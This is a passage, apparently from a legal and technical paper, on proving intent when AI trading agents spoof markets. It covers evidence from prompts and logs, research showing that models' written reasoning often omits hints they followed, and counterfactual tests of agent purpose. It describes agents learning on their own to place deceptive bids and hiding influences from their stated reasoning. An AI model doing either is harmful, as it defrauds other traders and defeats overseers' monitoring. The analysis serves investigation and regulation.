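| 28 September | The exchange writes that B's large bids keep disappearing just after its small offers fill, and asks why. The head of the desk leaves B running at full size. | Recklessness, once he has had time to look into it |
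| 12 October | The researcher reports that the large orders attract buyers to the small ones, and that B would earn only €8,500 without them. He replies, "Keep them. They do the work." | Intent, though he could contest it |
| 26 October | At his request, she adds a penalty to the reward whenever a large order fills, and retrains B. | Intent |

The low fill rate in August should have prompted questions, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because honest traders also cancel nearly all their orders. The report would have been a much clearer warning if it had shown that B's small orders on the other side were usually filled. The researcher knew more than the head of the desk, but a prosecutor can't combine her knowledge with his decision to prove intent. The prosecutor would have to show that the head of the desk had read the figures or deliberately avoided them.

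The exchange's letter changes his position because it informs him of the danger. He could reasonably take a day or two to investigate, and reducing the size of the orders in the meantime would help him. Running B at full size for another two weeks is hard to excuse.

By 12 October he knows that the large orders attract buyers and almost never trade. He could still say he would have been happy for the large bids to fill, but a jury might not believe him, given his reply. After 26 October that defence is practically gone, because he has asked for an agent that learns to avoid those fills. The researcher is now also at risk, because she built the penalty and knows what it is for.

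If B stops trading on 9 November, it will have placed about 20,000 large orders, roughly 5,000 in each fortnight. Under American law, spoofing requires intent when the order is placed, so what the head of the desk learned in October can't make September's orders spoofing. A regulator could use the spoofing ban for the last 10,000 orders and Rule 180.1, which covers recklessness, for most of the 5,000 before them. In a British civil case, the same dates would affect the fine.

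### Prompts, settings and tool logs

An agent built on a language model receives written instructions, or prompts, which are the closest equivalent to Coscia's requests to his programmer. An instruction to make the order book look full of buyers is direct evidence against whoever wrote it, but one to maximise profit reveals no more about intent than a reward for profit does.

However, something other than the prompt may have determined the agent's behaviour. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examines two groups of cryptocurrency trading agents that users had configured with numerical settings and written strategies. In one group, DXAP, each step up on a five-level risk setting was associated with a 0.425 increase in leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. The agents also saw a short list of the assets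 whose prices had risen most, and they chose an asset just inside the list 1.75 times as often as one just outside it.

When the written strategy conflicted with the setting for how often to trade, the strategy often overrode the setting in DXAP, while in DX Terminal Pro the setting limited what the strategy could do. An investigator therefore needs everything the agent received before an order, including the settings and market data. If a user capped buy orders at 400 lots and sell orders at ten, those caps may be better evidence of intent than the written strategy.

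Tool logs list the agent's requests to other software, such as fetching the order book or placing or cancelling an order. They are fairly reliable because an investigator can check them against the exchange's records. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. During live operation, the agent recorded which markets it had scanned and which it had filtered out, along with its probability estimates and its rationale for each selection.

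An explanation written after the trade is less useful. *Agentic Trading* warns that a language model may invent a strategic reason for a random failure, and recommends tying every explanation to an order number and a tamper-evident record of the data at the time. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), the agents had to write their plans in a private file before they could place any orders. Because such a plan comes before the trade, it can't be an excuse for how the trade turned out, but it might have little to do with what produced the order.

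### How much written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers test whether this text is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

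Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that in a 2025 test of this kind, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 openly available models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

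A firm that keeps only the agent's final explanation to its manager, and not the reasoning before it, will also lose much of the evidence. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the output from 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, looking for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A model can mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, without admitting that it followed it, so these figures may overstate how often the models disclosed the hint's influence.

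Trading agents get most of their information from tools, and this seems to make their reasoning less complete. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the reasoning of 15 models recorded a decision to tailor an answer to a user's preference. All 15 recorded it less often when information about the preference came from a tool call rather than the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

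These preferences concerned matters such as politics and ethics, and an order book is a different kind of information. But a trading agent also has to draw its own conclusions from raw data that a tool returns, and the 15 models disclosed least in that condition.

Evidence from trading agents supports the same conclusion. In DXAP, on 45% of the turns in which agents opened a position, they stated how far the price could move before they would be forced out of it. They chose the same position size whether or not they had stated this distance. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that one model's reasoning contained more words about urgency when it was about to trade and more about protecting its margin when it was holding out for a better price. The study treats this as suggestive and does not claim to know what caused the switch.

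The case for trusting a model's written reasoning is stronger when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which such reasoning tended to be accurate, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A model might need written steps to work out a complicated plan involving several orders, but probably not to decide to cancel one bid. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues for more caution, partly because models sometimes reach the right answer despite mistakes in their written steps. A court can still use the text as evidence, provided it doesn't treat it as a full explanation.

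An incriminating passage in an agent's written reasoning should carry much more weight than the lack of one. To use invented figures, suppose a spoofing agent writes down its plan in 40% of episodes and an honest agent writes something similar in 1%. Starting from even odds, finding such a passage raises the probability of spoofing to about 98%, while finding none lowers it only to about 38%. A firm therefore can't prove its agent innocent by producing pages of harmless reasoning.

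Even a log passage that sets out the whole scheme is evidence of how the agent was behaving, not a confession by a person. It is also a warning to anyone at the firm who read it. If the head of the desk opened the log on 28 September and saw a plan to attract buyers with a false bid, it would be much easier to prove when he became reckless.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. One method is a probe, a simple program that learns to predict something about a model from the numbers inside it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning. A model's internal state can therefore contain evidence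 that isn't in its text. However, training a probe for spoofing would require examples that investigators had already classified correctly.

Barton and colleagues tried something similar with forced closures of DXAP positions. They gave a small model the same information the trading agent had received, and the small model's internal state helped them identify 71 of 205 forced closures, compared with 57 using ordinary market and account data. The improvement appeared only once the small model had processed the order itself. Because the small model had not made the trades, the researchers rightly declined to conclude that the agent knew about the risk.

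*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or recognisable concepts. Another AI system, asked to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour, did no better with the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them, which a court would want to know about.

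The same kinds of tools have worked better on models that researchers deliberately trained to hide something. They might therefore help expose a developer who secretly trained a language model to spoof, but they are less useful when an agent learned to spoof simply by pursuing profit.

Some reinforcement-learning agents provide more direct evidence because they contain estimates of future reward. Suppose that when an agent places a 400-lot bid, its estimated reward is €300 if the bid doesn't fill and −€1,900 if it does. The agent has learned to place a bid whose estimated reward is higher if it doesn't fill. This feature separates spoofing from García Arenas's broader category of quote-based manipulation. An honest market maker may lose money on a particular fill, but when it places the order, it should expect to gain from fills on average.

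These estimates can be wrong, particularly if large orders were rarely filled during training. Some designs store them in a separate network that the agent doesn't need after training, so the firm may have deleted it. A negative estimate is evidence of what the agent learned to avoid, not of what its developers wanted. If a copy of the agent survives, investigators can check the estimates against its behaviour by running it on altered market data.

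## Testing an agent's purpose by changing its situation

An investigator who has a saved copy of a learned agent can run it through the same few seconds of trading as often as necessary, changing one thing each time. If the agent stops placing large bids when they can no longer help it sell, their purpose was probably to help it sell. This comes close to rerunning the original events, which is impossible with a human trader. Nobody can rerun the afternoon of 7 June 2016 without Diego Urra's small sell order to see whether he would still have bid for 444 lots.

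The method would be most useful when there are no incriminating messages to find, as in the case Byrd had in mind, where a responsible developer's agent learns to spoof by itself.

### Two agents that place the same order

Suppose an agent has offered 20 lots at the best price and will earn €200 if the offer fills. It can also bid for 400 lots just below the best bid. The offer has a 30% chance of filling in the next few seconds without the large bid and an 80% chance with it, because other traders react to the fuller order book. There is also a 1% chance that somebody fills the large bid, which would cost the agent €2,000.

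expected reward with the bid = 0.8 × 200 − 0.01 × 2,000 = €140

expected reward without the bid = 0.3 × 200 = €60

The agent therefore bids. A second agent faces the same chances but has a real use for the 400 lots, so it would gain €2,000 if its bid filled. It expects €180 with the bid and €60 without, so it places the same order.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends a result if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. To make this exact, they imagine the agent taking some other action and getting the same result anyway. An agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if, for at least one alternative *a*′,

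E[*u*(*a*)] ≤ E[*u*(*a*′), with *O* as it would have been under *a*]

E[*u*] is expected utility, which measures how much the agent values the likely outcomes. For a trading agent, expected reward can be used instead.

Suppose the first agent doesn't bid, but its offer still fills in every case where the bid would have made it fill. It then expects 0.8 × 200, or €160. That is more than the €140 it expects from bidding, so it was bidding to affect the sale.

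For the second agent, €160 is less than €180, so the sale alone doesn't explain the bid. If the agent also gets the 400 lots whenever the bid would have filled, it expects €180 without bidding and has no reason to bid. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for mixed motives by letting an agent intend a set of outcomes, provided no smaller set would explain the action. So the second agent, like the first, intends its bid to help sell the 20 lots, but it also wants the bid to fill.

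The answer can depend on which alternatives the expert considers. In one of the paper's examples, someone takes one of two jobs that pay the same. They intended to earn the money if the alternative was not working, but if the alternative was the other job, they intended only whatever else the job they chose offered. Experts on opposite sides of a spoofing case could similarly disagree about whether to compare the large bid with a small one or with no bid.

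Under the earlier definition, an agent intends only the best result it thinks possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in this rule in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose the best outcome for a video-recommending algorithm is that a user falls asleep with the app running. The definition implies that the algorithm intends this, although it can't make anyone fall asleep, and that it doesn't intend the ordinary viewing it does bring about.

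Ward and colleagues count a result as intended only in cases where the agent's choice caused it. The first agent's offer would fill without the bid in 30% of cases, and in another 20% it doesn't fill even with the bid. If the bid never deters a buyer, the agent intentionally causes the sale in the remaining 50%.

### Effects that an agent foresees but doesn't aim at

These definitions exclude side effects, but it isn't always obvious what counts as one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The person who pulls the lever doesn't intend that death, since they would have pulled it even if the side track had been empty. In another version, the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. The lever-puller then intended the death if the expert treats being hit and dying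 as one event, but intended only the hit if the expert treats them as separate events.

Deception in spoofing raises the same difficulty. The first agent needs other traders to react to heavy demand, but they don't have to be wrong about it, because 400 lots of real demand would have helped the agent just as much. An expert who treats seeing heavy demand and being mistaken about it as separate effects will conclude that the agent intended only the first, while an expert who treats them as one effect will conclude that it intended to deceive.

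Criminal law deals with side effects like this through the concept of oblique intent. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, describes a plane's owner who puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the owner intends the payout but not the passengers' deaths. Ashton adds a rule that an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it is almost certain to follow either from the action or from the result the agent wants. The second condition matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. It will probably kill nobody, but if the owner's plan works, the passengers will almost certainly die.

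By this reasoning the first agent obliquely intends to mislead, because it cancels nearly every large bid, so anyone the bid attracts is almost certainly wrong about demand. But using oblique intent to prove an intent to cancel would be a mistake because, like a recklessness test, it would also apply to honest market makers.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, goes too far in that direction when defining direct intent, which involves aiming at a result. The agent must have been free to act differently, able to observe or infer the result, and able to foresee that its action could cause it. It must also have aimed at the result, which Ashton would infer whenever some alternative was less likely to produce it. Ashton defends this inference on the grounds that courts already judge people's aims by their actions. But a market maker could always avoid cancelling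 a quote by never placing it, so by this test every market maker aims to cancel.

Ashton is more helpful on timing, which matters because an American prosecutor must prove that the trader already intended to cancel the order when placing it. An agent can intend a future action if it is already committed to taking that action in a certain situation. A policy that has stopped learning is committed in this way because training has fixed its response to each situation, or at least the probability of each response. An investigator can therefore run the agent forward several times from the moment the bid enters the book, to see what it does if the offer fills, if the bid starts to fill, or if neither happens. By contrast, the jury that convicted Gregg Smith had to infer his plan from his past orders and what his colleagues remembered.

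### Three changes to the market

The calculations so far require knowledge of the agent's expected rewards. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that doesn't. In simplified form, an agent intends *O* if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *O* guaranteed)

*M* is the situation and Γ(*M*) is the policy the agent follows in it. The two definitions provably agree if the agent always chooses the best policy for its situation and switches only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately.

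They applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of that agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin instead of heading for the end. The game's designers had meant both agents to pursue the coin, so asking the designers about the goal would have given the wrong answer for the first agent.

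A spoofing investigation could change the agent's situation in three ways. The table shows what each of the two invented agents expects to earn with and without the large bid.

| Situation | First agent, with bid | First agent, without | Second agent, with bid | Second agent, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal market | €140 | €60 | €180 | €60 |
| No small offer | −€20 | €0 | €20 | €0 |
| Small offer certain to fill | €180 | €200 | €220 | €200 |
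| Prices ignore displayed orders | €40 | €60 | €80 | €60 |

If each agent knows its situation and chooses the better option, the first agent bids only in the normal market and the second bids every time.

The first change is to remove every trace of the small offer from what the agent observes, including its entry in the agent's list of open orders and its share of the visible volume. If any trace remains, the agent will receive contradictory information. If the large bids disappear too, they depended on the offer. This doesn't prove spoofing, because a cautious market maker might bid only when it has an offer in the book that could offset the purchase.

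The second change, making the small offer certain to fill, helps separate these two explanations. The cautious market maker now has even more reason to bid because it can be sure of selling, while a spoofer has no reason to bid. But the agent has to be able to detect that the offer will fill. The tester could show it a book with so many bids from other traders that offers at that price always filled in its training. A real buyer might also respond to such a book, perhaps by bidding higher, so the tester should check whether the agent stops trying to buy or only changes its price.

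The third change stops displayed orders from affecting prices, so a large bid no longer attracts buyers. In principle, this is the most direct test of whether the agent bids to influence other traders.

None of the three runs directly tests whether the agent wants the large bid to trade, which matters under both the American ban and the British civil charge. A fourth run could make the large bid certain to fill. The first agent would then expect to lose €1,840 by bidding, while the second would expect to gain €2,160.

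### Why a trained policy may ignore the third change

An agent that has finished training will probably keep placing the large bid after prices stop responding to displayed orders. Just before it bids, it observes the same order book and the same small offer as before, and neither shows that the bid has stopped working.

An agent may keep bidding in this test even though it learned to bid only because large bids attracted buyers during training. A defence expert would therefore be wrong to tell the court that, because the agent kept bidding, its bids had nothing to do with influencing prices.

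*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a thermostat to illustrate the problem. If somebody converts the heater it controls into a cooler, the thermostat will carry on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, most reinforcement-learning policies adapt to a new environment only if retrained. The paper therefore distinguishes between changing the environment before the policy is chosen and changing it afterwards, when the policy can no longer adapt.

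The proper way to test a fixed policy is to repeat the training under different conditions. An expert might train ten agents in a market where prices respond to displayed orders and ten in one where they don't, keeping everything else, including the reward, the same. If nine of the first ten learn to place and cancel large bids and none of the second ten do, the market's response is very probably why training produced that behavior. This is strong evidence about the training process, but only indirect evidence about the agent that traded, which may have been unusual.

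Ashton and Franklin (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* about agents that learn by trial and error without building a model of the world. They suggest that such an agent may count as having intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. In practice, an investigator needs the firm's training simulator as well as the agent.

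An agent that plans with its own model of the market can respond to a changed market without retraining, provided the tester changes the model too. If the agent still predicts that large bids attract buyers, it will keep placing them. That mistake doesn't make its purpose innocent. Ashton points out that someone who plants a fake bomb believing it to be real still intends an explosion.

With a language model, the tester can describe the change in the prompt, but the description may have other effects. Ward and colleagues found an example with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, mentioning C-4 in English made it recognise the danger or give more weight to avoiding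 harm.

A trading agent might likewise stop bidding because a sentence about displayed orders reminded it of the rules on manipulation. One precaution is to repeat the test with a similar sentence that shouldn't change the agent's behavior. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple". The second result makes it less likely that GPT-4 stopped just because the user mentioned a fruit.

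### Objections to the tests

A firm could object that the simulator is not the real market. According to *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), a paper on agents controlled by language models, researchers can usually study what the agent would have done differently, but they have to simulate how its environment would have responded. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated market with and without prices that respond to displayed orders, and found that their results depended on the assumed response, which differs between stocks.

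This is a serious objection to the retraining test. It is weaker against the first two changes, because the expert can alter one part of the data the agent actually received and look only at the next order, without simulating how other traders would react. For retraining, the expert should repeat the test with several plausible market responses and report any that change the result.

A firm might also say it has updated the agent since the trades. The expert can check a saved copy by giving it the original data and seeing whether it places the same orders. If it does so throughout a long day of trading, it is probably the right version, or one that behaves the same way. If no copy passes, tests on later versions are much weaker evidence, particularly if the firm retrained the agent after learning of the investigation.

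Some agents also choose partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. Suppose an agent places the large bid in 70% of unchanged runs. A single changed run without the bid is weak evidence that the change had an effect, because the agent also omits the bid in 30% of unchanged runs. If the change had no effect, ten such runs in a row would happen only about six times in a million.

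*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures by AI agents, includes a suitable control. It restores the situation just before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action and lets the agent continue. It then compares the result with a "placebo" run, which follows the same procedure but keeps the original action. An expert in a spoofing case could alter the market data instead and compare those runs with runs in which nothing has changed.

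The expert must also decide how many situations to test. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes starting with what actually happened and, if the evidence is unclear, adding batches of similar situations until the evidence is clear enough or the number of situations reaches a limit. A later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), uses the same method. In litigation, the expert should choose the limit and the thresholds for clear evidence before seeing any results. Otherwise the other side could fairly complain that the expert kept looking until a pattern appeared, as it did about Hendrik Bessembinder's wider time window.

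The hardest objection is that the law requires a state of mind, and a behavioural pattern isn't one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' definition as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". The Model Penal Code, a template for American state criminal law, defines purpose as a person's "conscious object", and nobody has shown that a trading policy has one. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition could apply to a very wide range of systems. Even a three-line program that bids whenever it has an offer in the book would react to the first change.

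Ashton replies that the law already attributes intent to companies, which have no minds. But companies act through people, who do. Habits, which Ashton and Franklin discuss, are a better comparison because people can follow them intentionally without thinking about them each time. But one account they cite requires the person to have consciously formed the intention at some point, and an agent that learned by trial and error may never have done anything similar.

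They also mention a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff that fits spoofing well. A person intends an effect if they would regard the action as a failure without it. The American government argued much the same about Michael Coscia's large orders. If experiments showed that an agent's large bids were worth placing only if they didn't trade, that would establish what the bids were for. This would be useful evidence even if a court decided that the agent itself had no intent.

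### Tests of this kind in court

The courts that dealt with Coscia, Igor Oystacher, Avalon and Urra did not have to decide whether to accept a test like this, because people had designed the strategies or placed the orders. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* limited their approach to deterministic programs. These decisions leave open whether an experiment on a learned agent can serve as proof of intent.

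English judges may be reluctant to give a jury any formula for intent. Ashton quotes Lord Bridge's advice in *R v Moloney* (1985) that a trial judge should avoid elaborating on what intent means and leave it to the jury's good sense. An expert could still describe what the agent did when its situation changed. The expert could testify that the agent stopped placing large bids once its small offers were certain to fill, and leave the court to decide what that proved about anyone's intent. This would respect the limit that Judge Denise Cote set for Terrence Hendershott in the Avalon case.

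## Liability when no person intended the manipulation

A firm that trades bond futures with its own money builds a learned agent whose reward is profit less fees. Staff train the agent in a simulator where other traders react to displayed orders. They check that it respects its position limits and copes with a lost connection, but nobody thinks to check for spoofing. The agent goes live in March. Over the next 60 trading days it repeatedly places large bids, sells small quantities while those bids are in the book, and then cancels the bids. The large bids add €7,000 a day to its profit. In late May the exchange asks about the pattern, and the firm switches the agent off the same afternoon.

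In this invented case, no one specified the cancellations, chose them from a test report or ignored a warning, but the traders who bought from the agent were still misled.

### Which charges survive

The American spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel a bid at the moment it is placed, and nobody at the firm had that intent. Counterfactual tests might show that the large bids were worth placing only if they didn't trade, but a prosecutor can't charge the software that placed them. A regulator might try to hold the firm liable, because the Commodity Exchange Act treats the act of any "official, agent, or other person" working for a firm as the firm's own. But the words "or other person" imply that an agent has to be a person, and the Act's definition of a person covers individuals and organisations but not software. Even if a court accepted that software could be an agent, it would still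 have to find that the software had an intent that could be attributed to the firm.

The American charges of price manipulation and fraud fail for the same reason, as does the British criminal offence of creating a misleading impression.

Recklessness is more promising, because the regulator can look for it in people's decision to launch the agent. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, correctly argues that even CFTC Rule 180.1 presupposes a person capable of the required state of mind. The regulator would have to show an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger that was known or too obvious to miss. Byrd's experiment would help, because his agent also learned to spoof from a reward for profit in a market that reacted to its orders.

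The firm could answer that Byrd's simulation was designed to make spoofing possible and that the firm's competitors didn't test for it either. If they didn't, leaving out the test was hardly an extreme departure from ordinary care. On these facts the firm would probably win, particularly in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit looks for deliberate or conscious recklessness. Its defense would be much weaker if an employee had read Byrd's work and suggested a test that the firm refused to pay for.

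If the agent had traded shares, the SEC could have tried using section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. It prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on the purchaser in the offer or sale of securities. The section fits an agent that uses false bids to sell at a higher price, but it fits less well when an agent uses false offers to buy at a lower price, because the people misled are sellers. American futures law has no equivalent fraud charge based on negligence.

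Individual investors could face the same problem. LexBlog describes Robinhood's Agentic Trading, a service that lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a separate account and, if they choose, let it trade without approving each order. The customer assumes "all risk" for the agent's trades, which LexBlog says suggests that the customer is responsible even for criminal violations. But a contract with a broker can only determine who bears a loss, not whether the customer intended to cancel an order.

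### Whether the agent's bid was false

The British civil charge looks better suited to this case, because the FCA need not prove that anyone meant to manipulate the market. It must still prove that the agent's bids gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading signal. In *Burford*, Mr Justice Baker decided whether an offer was false by asking whether the seller wanted to sell at that price. It is unclear whose wishes a court should consider when an agent bids for 400 lots.

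A court or tribunal could consider what the firm's managers knew and intended. They would have honoured any trade and had no view about any particular bid, so on this approach they sent no signal that they knew to be untrue or did not mean. The FCA would then lose, although a human trader who placed the same orders for the same purpose would be liable.

Alternatively, the court could ignore intention and ask only what other traders would have concluded from the order book. That test would catch the agent, but it would also catch Baker's innocent seller, who offers at £10, finds no buyer and withdraws.

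A better approach is to ask what the agent's policy would have done with the bid. A large bid signals that someone is prepared to buy that quantity at that price. If the policy would have cancelled the bid as soon as anyone began to fill it, or as soon as the agent's small offer sold, most of that quantity was never really available. An expert can test this on a saved copy of the agent without deciding whether the agent has a mind. A market-making agent that cancels only because the price has moved would pass this test, since its bid was available on the terms it appeared to offer.

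This keeps Baker's reason for asking about intention, which was to find out whether the signal was true. But he and the Upper Tribunal were considering what people wanted, so the FCA would be asking a court to extend their reasoning. The extension would also not cover an agent that gains from a lopsided order book but gains more if its large bid fills, because that bid would be as available as it looked.

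### Duties to test and supervise

Regulators can hold a firm liable without proving manipulation if they can prove that it breached its duties to control its trading.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) | Brokers and dealers with direct access to a securities market, or that give it to customers | Automatic limits on orders before they reach the market; surveillance afterwards; a yearly review and certification by the chief executive |
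| CFTC Regulation 166.3 | Firms and individuals registered with the CFTC, if they have supervisory duties | Diligent supervision of how staff and agents handle accounts and other regulated business |
| CME Group Rule 432.W | Those subject to the exchange's rules | Diligent supervision of employees and agents |
| Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive, with its technical standard RTS 6; Britain carried both over when it left | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Testing before launch; real-time monitoring; a way to cancel all orders at once; automated surveillance for manipulation; a yearly self-assessment |

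The Market Access Rule's automatic limits work best against mistakes. They can stop an order that is far too large or that duplicates another, but a spoofer's bid may be within every limit, so the broker has to detect spoofing afterwards from the pattern of orders.

The CFTC's rule has a larger gap, because a firm that trades only its own money may not need to register. In 2015 the CFTC proposed registering some of these firms and setting standards for how they tested algorithms. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted principles that require futures exchanges to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading. An agent can spoof for months without causing such disruption. CME Group's rules apply directly to traders. One prohibits orders sent with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading, but the exchange would have to prove the recklessness.

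The firm in the example would have been easiest to catch under the European rules. Before launch, a firm must satisfy itself that its algorithm will not behave in an unintended way and will comply with the firm's legal obligations. During trading, alerts must reach its staff within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Its surveillance must cover cancelled orders as well as trades. A firm that tested for lost connections but not for manipulation, and learned of a three-month pattern from the exchange, would have trouble showing it had complied.

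Britain can also hold a manager responsible. An authorised firm must certify that the person who approves the launch of a trading algorithm is fit for the job. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can penalise the senior manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. These rules make it harder for anyone involved to claim that someone else was responsible for the algorithm.

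One rule for American brokers prohibits the trading pattern itself and has no express requirement of intent. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-22* describes the pattern as four events, which can happen in any order. A party enters several limit orders at different prices on one side of the market, supply and demand change, the party's orders on the other side trade, and the party cancels the first group of orders. A firm breaks the rule if it does this, or helps a customer do it, as a frequent pattern or practice. The rule took effect in December 2016. Nasdaq and another exchange already had similar rules, and SEC (2017) published a proposal for one at the New York Stock Exchange.

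An agent that layered bids in the share market would fit this description whatever its developers knew, but one that used a single large bid, as Diego Urra did, would not. The rule's weakness is that it may also cover an honest market maker who quotes at several prices on both sides and repeatedly cancels one side after a fill on the other. In practice, that market maker has to rely on FINRA's judgement about which patterns to pursue.

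This breadth is easier to accept because FINRA can use a fast procedure to order a firm to stop the trading, or to stop giving a customer access to the market, without anyone having to decide whether the trading agent's owner is dishonest. A hearing normally takes place within 15 days of the notice, and the panel must decide within ten days of receiving the transcript, whereas an ordinary case can take several years. FINRA expects to use the procedure only in extreme cases, after failing to resolve the matter with the firm.

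### What a supervision charge leaves out

Knight Capital, a large American broker, was the first firm that the SEC penalised under the Market Access Rule. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where an old function started running again on 1 August. In about 45 minutes, the system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them.

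Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013. The SEC did not need to find that anyone intended the orders or knew about them, because the violation was the lack of adequate controls. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that had learned to spoof, if its broker or owner was subject to a rule requiring such controls.

The FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets £12.6 million in August 2022 over a gap in its surveillance for market abuse. After the Market Abuse Regulation came into force, the firm took 18 months to identify and assess the risks that its surveillance had to cover. The FCA did not have to prove that anyone had used the gap to manipulate a price.

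A supervision charge punishes the firm for failing to supervise its agent, whether the agent misled the market for 60 days or never did. That helps the regulator, but it also means the firm does not become liable for manipulation, so traders who lost money have little to rely on in a lawsuit of their own. The firm may even keep its €420,000 profit unless the regulator can connect it to the missing control. If the firm had tested the agent properly and monitored it closely, but the spoofing was too unusual for the tests or monitoring to detect, there may be no breach.

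### Judging the conduct by its effects

In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) argues for rules that are more neutral about a trader's intent and aim directly at market quality. He would rely less on severe punishment after the fact and more on advance rules and milder sanctions. His argument builds on benchmark experiments he conducted with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, in which agents trained by either of two methods learned to manipulate.

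The experiments also give a reason not to wait for victims to complain. Other traders in the simulated market gained from the manipulator's losing trades, so they had no incentive to report the manipulation unless they had a stake in the benchmark.

The main objection to liability based on effects alone is that a genuine bid for 400 lots can raise the price as much as a false one, and the firm that placed it may have a good reason to cancel it. If regulators fined firms on that basis, market makers would display smaller quantities or quote wider spreads to protect themselves. Milder sanctions would reduce this danger but not remove it, since an honest firm would still have to explain itself every time. A rule about effects is easier to defend if it only lets the regulator order a firm to stop, as FINRA's procedure does.

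Alessio Azzutti has likewise argued that the EU's rules may not deter manipulation by learned agents, because their ideas about liability were developed for people. With Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl, he proposed regulating trading systems from design through use in the market. This would have required the firm in the example to think about spoofing before March. But it adds costs for every firm, including those whose agents would never have spoofed, and a firm can complete all the paperwork without asking whether its agent could learn to manipulate the market.

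### Negligence and strict liability

In December 2023, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, or FAIRR Act. As Rauterberg describes it, the bill would have removed any scienter requirement for securities violations by an AI system unless the person who deployed it "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. He considers this essentially a negligence standard. Unlike ordinary negligence, it would require the firm to show what it did to prevent the violation, which is useful because the firm has the training records.

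The firm in the example would probably be liable under a negligence standard, because it ran no test for a risk that researchers had already described. But it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable care before there is an accepted test. A judge who knows how the agent went wrong can easily name the experiment that would have revealed the problem. If regulators published a minimum set of tests, firms would know what was expected of them, although some would do only the minimum.

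Strict liability avoids this argument by holding the firm liable however careful it was. Supporters argue that the firm chose to use the agent, kept the profits and was best placed to control it. Critics object that a firm can't guard against behaviour it couldn't have foreseen, and that a fine implies blame.

A milder version would only make the firm return the profits. This seems fair even if nobody was at fault, but it would be a weak deterrent. If regulators caught half of all agents like this one, a firm with such an agent would earn €420,000, repay it half the time and keep €210,000 on average, so it would have no financial reason to look for spoofing.

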